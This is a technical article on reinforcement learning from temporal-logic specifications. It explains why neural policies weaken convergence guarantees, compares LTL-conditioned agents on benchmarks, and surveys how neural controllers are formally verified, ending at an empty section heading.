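Specifying a task in temporal logic arguably leaves the designer with as many choices as before. For the cart-pole task, Adalat and Belardinelli had to choose two formulas, two weights and two functions that turn angle and position into degrees of truth, and the hand-written reward still did better. Potentials, the number θ and the weight on the formula are further choices, and each can go wrong in a different way. A designer who cannot specify a reward exactly may also struggle to specify the requirements exactly. The formula can contain mistakes that only a specialist would notice, and specialists are scarce.

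However, mistakes are easier to find in a formula than in a numerical reward. Anyone who knows the logic can find the mistake in the override formula on paper, before any training, by checking it against a single imagined run. The progress reward that scored 0.39 for an unfinished task and 0.34 for a finished one can be shown to be wrong only because the formula defines "finished". Ambadkar and colleagues can prove their repairs sound because whether one formula implies another is a mathematical question. A designer usually has to train a policy and watch it to find out what behavior a collision penalty of 0.3 leads to.

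People can review an LTL formula clause by clause, which is a good reason to write the task as one, but they cannot review the labels this way. If a classifier decides from an image whether the robot is in room A, its mistakes show up only on images for which somebody already knows the right answer. For a robot that works from a camera, much of the design problem therefore lies in the classifier, whose output the formula depends on.

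## What changes when the policy and the value function are neural networks?

A learned controller usually has neural networks for its policy and value function as well as its classifier. The value function estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Both are networks because positions and speeds are real numbers, and no table can list all their values. A cart balancing a pole has four such numbers, which are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A table that divides each of them into 100 steps has 100 million cells, and a boat with six numbers would need a trillion. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that a coarse grid misrepresents the system, while a fine one makes learning slow and computationally demanding.

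A network replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable numbers, the weights θ. It takes the system's state and the automaton's state as input and returns an estimate Q_θ(s, a) for each action. Only the system's half of the product is continuous, since the automaton still has a handful of states. The neural version of Q-learning changes all the weights at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a).$$

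The bracketed term is the same as before. The gradient ∇ measures how strongly each weight affects the estimate for (s, a). A network is used because what it learns about one state carries over to similar states, but this also invalidates most of the guarantees in the previous sections.

### Where the tabular proofs stop

Q-learning converges if the learner tries every action in every state again and again. A cart subject to random disturbances almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the learner's estimate for a new state comes from experience in similar states. The convergence proof does not cover the quality of this extrapolation.

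The proof also requires each update to change only one entry. In a network, raising the estimate for one state raises it for others, including some where it was already right.

A third step concerns the discount factors. Their safe thresholds in the sink and two-discount schemes rely on the gap between the best and next-best policies of a finite product. A network that outputs a motor force can represent infinitely many policies, and the gap can shrink to zero, as with the robot that drove ever more slowly past a hazard. Kazemi and Soudjani (2020), in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the sink scheme's guarantee fails in a continuous system, and prove convergence only under an extra assumption on the system.

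The limit-average translation from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* fails in continuous systems with random disturbances. Its reward machine gives a reward only once the observed transitions contain a closed loop that satisfies the formula, but the robot never returns to exactly the same state, so the reward stays at 0. The PAC bounds don't help either, because they grow with the number of states.

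### Values that grow without limit

Updates to shared weights can fail to converge at all, even to the wrong values. Suppose the corridor robot is in the hall, its next move takes it to room B, and the episode ends there. No reward is left to earn, so both true values are 0. The approximation has a single weight w and estimates the value of the hall as w and that of room B as 2w, so setting w = 0 gives both true values exactly.

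Let the discount factor be 0.99, the step size 0.1 and the initial weight 1. An update in the hall moves w towards 0.99 × 2w, which multiplies it by 1 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 1.098. An update in room B moves the estimate 2w towards 0, which multiplies w by 0.6. If the learner makes one update in each place per run, w shrinks towards 0 by about a third per run. If it updates only in the hall, w is 2.5 after 10 updates and about 11,500 after 100. With updates in both places, w grows if the learner makes at least six updates in the hall for each one in room B.

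Three ingredients have to come together for this to happen:

- **Bootstrapping.** The target contains the learner's own estimate. If the target were the reward actually collected by the end of the run, which is 0, each update in the hall would multiply w by 0.9.
- **Off-policy data.** The updates do not follow the frequencies with which the current policy visits the states. A robot that learns only from its own latest runs enters room B once for every time it leaves the hall.
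- **Approximation.** With a table, the hall's entry moves towards 0.99 times the entry for room B, which itself falls to 0, whatever the ratio of updates.

A lower discount factor makes divergence less likely. With 0.6, it takes 26 updates in the hall for each one in room B.

Temporal-logic learners often use off-policy data deliberately. Several of the methods for handling sparse rewards replay each step once for every automaton state, which trains the network on pairs that the current policy rarely visits. Most of the agents described below instead use PPO, which learns from its own recent runs but needs a lot of simulation, with one study using 15 million steps per environment.

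### Why a high discount factor is hard on a network

For never-ending tasks, Yang and colleagues group the sink scheme and its relatives as "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives, because they match the formula only when their parameters reach a limit, which no learner does. Bozkurt and colleagues came close to that limit in their experiments, with a discount factor of 0.99999 between accepting visits. Values this close to the limit cause two difficulties for a network.

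The first is slow and fragile convergence. When a learner updates every state once, the largest error in its values falls to at most γ times its previous size. The convergence proofs rely on this contraction. A network cannot store the updated values exactly, so each round also adds a small error e. Over many rounds, these errors can add up to e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ). The table assumes rewards scaled so that all values lie between 0 and 1.

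| Discount factor | Rounds to shrink an error 100-fold | Possible final error if each round adds 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.1 |
| 0.99999 | about 460,000 | 100 |

The bound in the last row is useless because no value exceeds 1. It is a worst case, but it shows that the contraction guarantees little at this discount factor.

The second difficulty is that the differences in value between actions become tiny. In the patrolling corridor with the dry floor, suppose the robot is in the hall and B is due. Turning left once and then resuming the patrol takes two extra steps on average. This lowers the value by about 0.0045 if both discount factors are 0.99, and by about 0.00002 with Bozkurt and colleagues' 0.99999. If the network's error favours turning left by more than this difference, the robot turns left every time it is in the hall with B due. It then shuttles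 between the hall and room A forever, and its satisfaction probability falls from 1 to 0.

Under eventual discounting the difference is exactly 0, because delay between accepting visits is not discounted, so the robot cannot use even perfect values to decide which way to turn. Kazemi and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that methods with a high discount factor work when the differences between actions are large, and that over long horizons a network may lack the "resolution" to tell the best action from the others.

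Lowering the discount factor helps the network but can change the task, even in a deterministic system. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six cells in a row and the goal at the far end. The steps towards the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying costs 10 in total and going to the goal costs 11.4, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. With 0.95, the totals are 20 and 13.1, so the optimal policy does reach it.

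### Is discounting well defined for a task that never ends?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They consider continuing tasks, in which a robot runs indefinitely without resets. A discounted-optimal policy is by definition at least as good as every other policy from every state. Such a policy always exists when policies are stored as tables, but a network may be unable to represent it. Of two policies the network can represent, each may be better from some states and worse from others, in which case "the best representable policy" is not well defined.

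In a small example of the problem, a machine moves back and forth between two rooms forever and can use tool a or tool b in each. Tool a earns 1 in the first room, tool b earns 1.1 in the second, and each earns nothing in the other room. The best policy uses a in the first room and b in the second, but suppose the network's input does not distinguish the rooms, so the policy must use the same tool in both. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are as follows.

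| Policy | From the first room | From the second room | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tool a | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
| Always tool b | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.55 |

Neither tool is better from both rooms. One way to rank them is to weight the rooms by how likely the machine is to start in each. If it always starts in the first room, tool a ranks higher, even though the starting room does not affect the machine's long-run behaviour. Naik and colleagues consider this weighting inappropriate for continuing tasks. Another way is to weight the rooms by how much time the machine spends in each. Tools a and b then score 5.0 and 5.5, which are their average rewards divided by 1 − γ, so the discount factor no longer affects the ranking. A third way is to raise the discount factor, since tool b is better from both rooms when it exceeds 0.909. However, such a threshold generally depends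 on the unknown system, and Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become unstable as the discount factor approaches 1. They conclude that learners should maximise the average reward.

For much of the work on temporal logic, it is reasonable for the objective to depend on the starting state and to give more weight to early steps. The probability of satisfying a formula also depends on the starting state, and one early collision permanently violates "always avoid the obstacle". Agents that train in episodes also have a well-defined objective, the expected discounted return from the start of an episode, which ranks any two policies. However, this ranking may not match how likely the policies are to satisfy the formula.

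The objection is stronger for a robot that patrols without resets. Naik and colleagues still allow discounting there, as a tuning parameter in an algorithm whose objective is the average reward. Kazemi and colleagues cite the argument as a reason for switching to average rewards, but their convergence theorem covers only finite systems.

### What the theorems promise a neural learner

Some existing theorems concern the learning algorithm and hold only for finite systems. Hasanbeig and colleagues' optimality proof has this limit, as does their method for computing the learned policy's satisfaction probability. For the neural version of their algorithm, they report experiments and write that guarantees for infinitely many states are not possible in general.

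Other results concern the reward and don't cover training. Under their extra assumption, Kazemi and Soudjani prove that the best score in a variant of the sink scheme converges to the best satisfaction probability. They also train on the negation of the formula. Since the sink scheme never underestimates a probability, its score for the negated formula is an upper bound on the chance of failure, so 1 minus this score is a lower bound on the chance of success. In their two case studies, the cart with a pole and a boat, plain training on the sparse reward did not converge within 24 hours. With a sequence of labelling functions to guide the learner, training took less than an hour and a half.

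The bound of Voloshin and colleagues for eventual discounting carries over to networks better than most because its proof does not depend on the number of states or policies. The proof uses only the fact that, for each policy π, the score multiplied by 1 − λ lies between the satisfaction probability and that probability plus ln(1/λ) Oπ, where Oπ is the expected number of accepting visits in the runs that fail. The bound can therefore be applied to the set of policies that a given network can represent.

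Suppose training ends with a policy π̂ whose scaled score is within η of the best that any setting of the weights achieves. The satisfaction probability of any other representable policy is at most its own scaled score, which is at most the scaled score of π̂ plus η. This gives

$$\sup_{\pi}\Pr[\pi\models\varphi]-\Pr[\hat\pi\models\varphi]\;\le\;\eta+\ln\frac1\lambda\;O_{\hat\pi}.$$

With λ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and an average of 10 accepting visits per failing run, the trained policy falls short of the best representable one by at most 0.15. The published theorem assumes η = 0, meaning that training finds the exact maximum. Gradient-based training of a network does not guarantee this, and a learner that gets stuck early may end with η close to 1. In a continuous system, the average number of accepting visits per failing run can also be infinite.

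In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) extend this bound to a single policy that takes the formula as an input, with the probabilities averaged over a distribution of formulas. For efficiency, they train with ordinary discounting instead of eventual discounting, which gives the same return to a robot that reaches its goal in 10 steps and one that takes 10,000. They acknowledge that the resulting policies are "not guaranteed to be probability-optimal". So for the agents that perform best in practice, no theorem connects the trained policy to the satisfaction probability, and the evidence that they satisfy their formulas comes from test runs.

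### One network for many formulas

Recent methods train a network once and then apply it to formulas that were not used in training. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL does this in four steps.

1. It translates the new formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. It searches the automaton for all paths that lead to a cycle through an accepting state.
3. It turns each path into a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal consists of labels to reach and labels to avoid on the way. For "visit blue and green again and again and never touch yellow", one sequence is "reach blue, avoid yellow", then "reach green, avoid yellow", and so on in a loop.
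4. It picks the sequence with the highest estimated value and follows it until the automaton changes state, then picks again.

During training, the robot receives random sequences. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching a label it should avoid. The sequences start short and get longer as the robot improves. The network can read an endless sequence only if it is cut off after a few rounds of its loop.

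Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on six complex formulas in ZoneEnv, a simulated world in which a robot uses distance sensors to navigate between coloured zones. DeepLTL satisfied each formula in 90 to 98 percent of attempts. The main competing method, GCRL-LTL, trains a policy to reach single labels and plans over the automaton with a graph search. It succeeded in 85 to 89 percent of attempts and usually took about one and a half times as many steps as DeepLTL.

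*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which gives the network only the current subgoal. A new formula may produce a longer sequence of subgoals than any in training, but each subgoal is of a kind that appeared in training. A penalty of −1 for a violation can be worth risking for a quick success, so GenZ-LTL also trains a second value function that estimates the worst violation still to come. Training then maximises the reward subject to the constraint that this estimate shows no violation, with a penalty weight that depends on the state.

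GenZ-LTL's third technique reduces the size of the network's input. Suppose the robot has one ring of distance sensors per colour. For the subgoal "reach blue, avoid yellow and green", GenZ-LTL gives the network the blue readings and, for each direction, the smaller of the yellow and green readings. The input is then two rings of readings, however many colours there are. This requires the sensors for all labels to work the same way.

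### Success and violation rates

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on a benchmark with 19 environment variants. The navigation tasks take place in ZoneEnv and in LetterWorld, a small grid with randomly placed letters. Variants include a wheeled and a four-legged robot, camera images in place of distance sensors, moving zones and several robots. In the manipulation tasks, an arm with seven joints must reach some coloured regions and avoid others. The benchmark does not include grasping.

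For formulas that can be decided in a finite run, each test run ends in success, in violation, or at the time limit with neither. The table gives the success rate followed by the violation rate, averaged over five trained networks with 100 runs each. "Familiar" formulas come from the training distribution, and "new" formulas come from a different one.

| Environment and formulas | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
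|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, familiar | 0.76 / 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.00 |
| LetterWorld, new | 0.66 / 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.03 | 0.94 / 0.00 |
| ZoneEnv, familiar | 0.85 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.09 | 0.98 / 0.01 |
| ZoneEnv, new | 0.63 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.96 / 0.01 |
| Arm, familiar | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.98 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Arm, new | 0.82 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

New formulas lowered the success rate of every method in the two navigation worlds, and GenZ-LTL's rate fell the least. The success rate of an older method that feeds the whole formula to the network fell to 4 percent or less on new formulas everywhere. Longer sequences and more labels to avoid also reduced success, even for GenZ-LTL.

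When Guo and colleagues applied policies trained for one robot to a team, success rates fell further. On tasks that required all robots to be in the same region at once, GCRL-LTL reached 44 percent, DeepLTL 51 percent and GenZ-LTL 69 percent. The policies had no way to communicate, and the tests ignored collisions between robots.

The group that developed GenZ-LTL also created the benchmark, and the benchmark's sensors fit the method's way of reducing the input. The group's earlier paper introducing the method reported similar results. On eight of the harder formulas, GenZ-LTL averaged 95 percent in LetterWorld and 98 percent in ZoneEnv, compared with 76 and 87 percent for DeepLTL.

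Reported success rates for the same method can differ between evaluations. DeepLTL succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of attempts on LetterWorld formulas in its own paper, but in only 87 percent on average when Guo and colleagues tested it on formulas from that paper. Hardly any of the failed runs violated the formula, so most of them ran out of time. The later tests always used the network's most probable action. A deterministic policy can get stuck in a loop that a random one would leave, which may explain part of the gap.

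Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. A robot that has to reach green later must therefore plan ahead, which a method that considers only one subgoal at a time cannot do. On the three formulas that required this, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49, 65 and 51 percent of runs and DeepLTL in 88, 89 and 78 percent. On the other five, GenZ-LTL succeeded in more than 90 percent. Guo and colleagues had already noted that their own method, by solving subgoals greedily, can miss a solution that exists.

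The paper's new method, StructLTL, reached 92 to 94 percent on those three formulas. Like DeepLTL, it gives the network a sequence of subgoals, but it represents each as a short logical condition. For example, DeepLTL might list the label sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} as acceptable, while StructLTL uses the condition "a and not c". The network can then combine conditions it learned separately. An attention mechanism weighs later subgoals by their relevance to the current one, which lets the robot prepare for them.

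The difference is largest in a simulated warehouse, where several labels can hold at once, for example "in region B" and "carrying a crate". On ten formulas there, StructLTL succeeded in 80 to 99 percent of runs and DeepLTL in 52 to 99 percent. GenZ-LTL's sensor reduction doesn't apply in the warehouse, and a version without it succeeded in 6 to 99 percent. When all methods were trained on conditions with at most two conjoined labels and tested on conditions with three, StructLTL reached 77 to 97 percent, while DeepLTL fell to between 4 and 12 percent on the three hardest tasks. But GenZ-LTL with its sensor reduction finished tasks in fewer steps than StructLTL in the modified ZoneEnv, and both other methods did better than StructLTL on one warehouse formula.

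### What a finite run shows about an infinite formula

All these rates come from runs that stop. What they reveal about the satisfaction probability depends on the kind of formula. For "eventually goal", the success rate estimates a lower bound on this probability, because a run that reaches the time limit counts as a failure although it might have succeeded later. With a deadline in the formula, it estimates the probability itself. (Its statistical error is a separate matter.)

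For "always avoid the obstacle", the share of runs without a collision instead estimates an upper bound on the probability of satisfying the formula, since a collision could still come later. A finite run can't show whether the robot would keep patrolling forever, so SpecRLBench sets the success rate to 0 by definition for formulas about infinite behaviour. It reports how often the robot violated each formula's accompanying safety clause, and how many accepting visits it made in runs without a violation. The table gives the violation rate followed by the visits. "Response" formulas require one visit to follow another, and "recurrence" formulas describe patrols.

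| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 0.47 / 6.2 | 0.21 / 26.0 | 0.01 / 60.5 |
| LetterWorld, recurrence | 0.56 / 2.2 | 0.37 / 13.0 | 0.03 / 49.5 |
| ZoneEnv, response | 0.44 / 30.4 | 0.32 / 43.9 | 0.05 / 55.8 |
| ZoneEnv, recurrence | 0.46 / 30.3 | 0.34 / 44.6 | 0.04 / 54.9 |
| Arm, response | 0.20 / 9.6 | 0.06 / 9.4 | 0.01 / 13.1 |
| Arm, recurrence | 0.25 / 9.6 | 0.06 / 8.4 | 0.00 / 12.0 |

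The average visit counts exclude runs with a violation, which makes the weaker methods look better. GCRL-LTL's average of 2.2 visits in LetterWorld, for example, covers only the 44 percent of runs without a violation.

Fifty-five completed rounds are good evidence that a robot can patrol, but the violation rate of 0.04 is harder to interpret. If the risk stays constant over time, the chance of a violation is 34 percent over a run ten times as long and 98 percent over one a hundred times as long, and the probability of satisfying the infinite formula is 0. If instead all violations happen early, because the zones in some random layouts leave too little room at the start, that probability could be 0.96. The violation rate alone does not distinguish these cases, but the times at which violations occurred would help.

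Guo and colleagues' results on GenZ-LTL suggest that the risk of violating the specification grows with time. For formulas about infinite behaviour, they ran the policies for ten times as long as in training. In ZoneEnv, the violation rate on these formulas was between 3 and 7 percent for GenZ-LTL and between 13 and 39 percent for DeepLTL. On formulas that a finite run can settle, the averages were about 1 percent for GenZ-LTL and 3 to 4 percent for DeepLTL. The two groups of formulas differ in more than run length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

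One SpecRLBench formula for the arm requires the gripper to eventually enter the yellow region and stay there forever, while always avoiding three other regions. GenZ-LTL had a violation rate of 0.00 but averaged only one accepting visit per run. The gripper kept out of the forbidden regions but hardly stayed in the yellow one. DeepLTL averaged 0.8 visits and GCRL-LTL 1.9, so by this measure none of the three came close to doing the task.

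For some systems, a policy can pass nearly every finite test and still have probability 0 of satisfying the infinite formula. Kazemi and Soudjani model their cart with normally distributed noise on the pole's angular speed at every step, and their formula requires the pole to stay upright always. Normal noise has no upper limit, so every step carries a tiny but positive chance of a shock that topples the pole. Every policy therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0, even one that keeps the pole up for a million steps in nearly every test. The same is true of the robot that stays on the worn dock, and in both cases a time limit in the formula again separates good controllers from bad ones.

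## Why is a trained neural controller hard to verify?

Test runs estimate how often a policy fails, but they cannot show that it never fails. For a small finite system, a direct calculation can show this. Fixing the policy turns the product MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. Under the patrol policy for the corridor, the chain moves forever among five pairs and can get from any of them to any other, so with probability 1 it visits each of them infinitely often. One of the five is the accepting pair (B, q₀), so the satisfaction probability is exactly 1.

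When the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, it is the solution of a set of linear equations. Take the errand "go to room A, then return to room B" and the robot that tosses a coin at every step. Once the robot has reached A, let a be its chance of success from room A and h its chance from the hall. With the 0.1 chance of a slip,

$$a=0.1\,a+0.45\,h,\qquad h=0.1\,h+0.45\,a+0.45,$$

which gives h = 2/3 and, as before, a = 1/3.

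Model checking determines whether a discrete model satisfies a formula. In the version without probabilities, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, a program explores all possible executions and either confirms the formula or returns a run that violates it. A neural policy makes this no harder, because the program can evaluate the network once in each state and record the action. Verification becomes difficult when the states can't be listed, as with a cart whose state consists of four real numbers.

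*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides verification methods by how many steps they cover. Step-wise verification checks whether the policy can choose a bad action anywhere in a given set of states, ignoring what happens afterwards. Multi-step verification checks whether the closed loop can ever fail. A policy can pass the step-wise check everywhere and still fail the multi-step one, because small errors add up over a long run.

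### A single decision

In the survey's example of a step-wise check, a robot's network takes distance-sensor readings and computes a score for "forward", "left" and "right". The robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is straight ahead, "forward" must never score highest, even if every sensor reading is off by some small amount. In general, given a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, the check determines whether any input in X gives an output in Y.

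Most of these networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive (the neuron is "active") or outputs 0 otherwise. For a fixed set of active neurons, the whole network would be a linear function and easy to verify. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive.

Verifying a network with ReLU neurons is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method. To see why, consider a logical puzzle that asks for truth values satisfying many clauses such as "p or not q or r", and turn it into a network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the sum of all clause neurons is 0 exactly when every clause holds. The inputs could also be fractions between 0 and 1, so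 a second output adds up p − ReLU(2p − 1) over all variables, which is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. Deciding whether some input makes both outputs 0 is therefore the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

The annual competition for verification tools includes a benchmark of networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables. The benchmark is meant to catch faulty verifiers, since the right answers are known in advance (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

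Exact solvers work through the combinations of active and inactive neurons but try to skip most of them. Some work like solvers for logical puzzles. They assume that a neuron is active, derive the consequences, and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Others write the network as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable z for each neuron. If the neuron's input x lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, its output y must satisfy

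$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge x,\quad y\le u\,z,\quad y\le x-\ell(1-z),\quad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting z = 1 forces y = x, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. If a violation exists, an exact solver returns an input that causes it, which helps with debugging. The solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Bounds in place of cases

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It computes a set that contains every output the policy can produce on X but may be too large. If this set does not touch the forbidden region, the policy is safe on X. If it lies entirely inside the forbidden region, the policy is unsafe, and if it overlaps the region only partly, the result is inconclusive.

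The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, keeps track of linear bounds instead. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it works. If a neuron's input x lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose its output:

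$$\alpha x\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(x-\ell)}{u-\ell},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

If x cannot change sign, the neuron is linear and needs no approximation. The tool works backwards from the output through the layers, replacing each neuron by one of its two bounding lines, chosen by the sign of the neuron's weight. This gives a single linear function of the inputs that is never above the true output, and its minimum over a box of inputs is easy to compute. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The tool can also adjust the slopes α to tighten the bound.

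The verifier first searches for a violation by following gradients, because one bad input is enough to disprove the property. If it finds none and its bound is too loose to prove the property, it cuts the box of inputs in two and computes a new bound for each half. The bound is tighter in a smaller box because more neurons keep the same sign throughout. The verifier cuts either the longest side or the side with the largest product of length and the bound's slope in that direction. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. For networks with thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on whether single neurons are active instead.

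The standard test case is a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each has 5 inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Checking one property originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check. Its largest benchmark network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, however. In a test on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and ran out of time on 2,994. It timed out on 14.3 percent of checks for a wide network that had to tolerate small changes to the image, but on 1.3 percent for a wide network that had to tolerate changes four times as large.

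Reinforcement-learning policies for small control tasks are usually much smaller than image classifiers. Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on several such policies, including ones for a cart with a pole and a lunar lander, and found that bound-propagation methods outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Finding every state in which a policy chooses a forbidden action is harder than finding one. For a network that advises pilots on climbing and descending, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all such states. An approximate method found about 91 percent of them in 13 seconds.

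Verifiers can also be wrong, because they calculate with rounded numbers while the property concerns exact ones, and rounding can change the result in a borderline case. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues also describe a benchmark with violations hidden where the usual gradient search is unlikely to find them, which exposes tools that wrongly report a proof.

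### The closed loop

A closed loop feeds the network's output back into its next input, so an overestimate at one step makes the next one larger. A system with one number x as its state is enough to show this. Its controller has two neurons:

$$u=-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad x'=x+u.$$

The second neuron outputs 0 when x is positive, and the first outputs 0 when x is negative. In both cases x' = 0.5x, so if x starts between −1 and 1, the interval of possible states halves in width at every step.

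Interval arithmetic bounds both neurons between 0 and 1, which gives the exact range of u, −0.5 to 0.5. Adding x, which lies between −1 and 1, gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. This interval is too wide because the calculation ignores that u is negative whenever x is positive, so it adds the largest x to the largest u although the two never occur together. The same error recurs at each step, so the interval grows by a factor of 1.5 each time.

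Linear bounds keep x as a symbol, so the dependence survives. With lower slopes of 0 for both neurons,

$$0.75x-0.25\;\le\;x'\;\le\;0.75x+0.25,$$

and for x in [−1, 1] this gives [−1, 1]. With lower slopes of 1, the bounds are 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25, which give the true interval [−0.5, 0.5]. Splitting at zero also works, whatever the slopes. On [0, 1] both neurons keep their sign, so the bounds become the exact formula x' = 0.5x and the result is [0, 0.5]. The other half gives [−0.5, 0]. The table shows the largest |x| that each method allows.

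| Steps | True value | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds, slope 0 | Linear bounds, split at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 | 1 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 1 | 0.001 |

Suppose the requirement is that |x| stays below 2 for ten steps. It holds with a wide margin, but after only two steps interval arithmetic can no longer prove it.

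Splitting also helps interval arithmetic, though it needs many more pieces. With 20 equal pieces, the first step gives [−0.55, 0.55], about 10 percent too wide. Cutting each side of a box into 20 pieces produces 64 million boxes for a system with six state variables and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for one with twelve. Linear bounds need fewer boxes, but in a larger network each neuron changes sign along its own boundary. These boundaries rarely line up with the sides of a box, and no single cut like x = 0 makes everything exact.

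Another error comes from the shape a tool uses to represent the set of possible states. Suppose the state has two variables and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. A square of possible states stays the same size, but the upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the tool draws a new box after every step, the box is 32 times too wide after ten steps. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. More flexible shapes reduce it but take longer to compute. A tool can also treat ten steps as one network containing ten consecutive copies of the controller, which avoids the intermediate boxes but makes the network ten times as large.

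Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how much such errors matter for a simulated rover. A network with two layers of 128 neurons steers the rover using estimates of position and heading that may be slightly wrong. They computed the set of states from which the rover might hit an obstacle, using both the tool NNV 2.0, which drew a new box after every step, and their own method, which solves an equation on a grid. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took less than half a minute on a graphics card. However, the grid already had a million points for three variables, and like the tables of Q-learning, it becomes too large when there are many variables.

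### What current tools can prove

Every year, developers of closed-loop verification tools run them on a common set of problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on twelve problems with known equations of motion and controllers of at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that every run from a given set of starting states meets the requirement.

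| Problem | Length of run | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets of states | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Double pendulum | 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Drone reaching and holding a height | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
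| Cart balancing a pole | 10 s | 227 s, for fewer starting states | no proof | not reported |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no proof | not reported | no proof |

The fourth tool, immrax, reported results on fewer problems and changed the way the controller acts.

Most of the verification effort goes into splitting the set of starting states into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach needed 225 pieces for the double pendulum and 1,024 for the drone. JuliaReach proved the drone's requirement only after the range of each uncertain starting value was shrunk by a factor of 100. For the cart, CORA had to reduce the ranges to 40 percent of their original size. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run contains 500 decisions. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this many repetitions make the bounds too loose.

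The docking problem is hard to verify even though its equations of motion are linear, its state has four variables, and its controller, trained with reinforcement learning, makes only 40 decisions. Simulated runs behave well, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, which limits the spacecraft's speed by a nonlinear function of its distance. The size of the starting set also matters, since JuliaReach found a proof once the range of starting speeds was halved.

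The two navigation controllers have the same size and do the same task, but one was trained on whole sets of states and the other on single states. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it, compared with 640 for the other. The training method can therefore affect how hard a controller is to verify more than its size does.

Finding a violation is much quicker than proving that there is none. For a simulated airplane whose controller breaks its requirement, three tools found a violation in 2 to 7 seconds. Progress on the hard problems is slow. Some tools became faster between 2025 and 2026, but the list of problems they could settle hardly changed.

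### The formula and unlimited time

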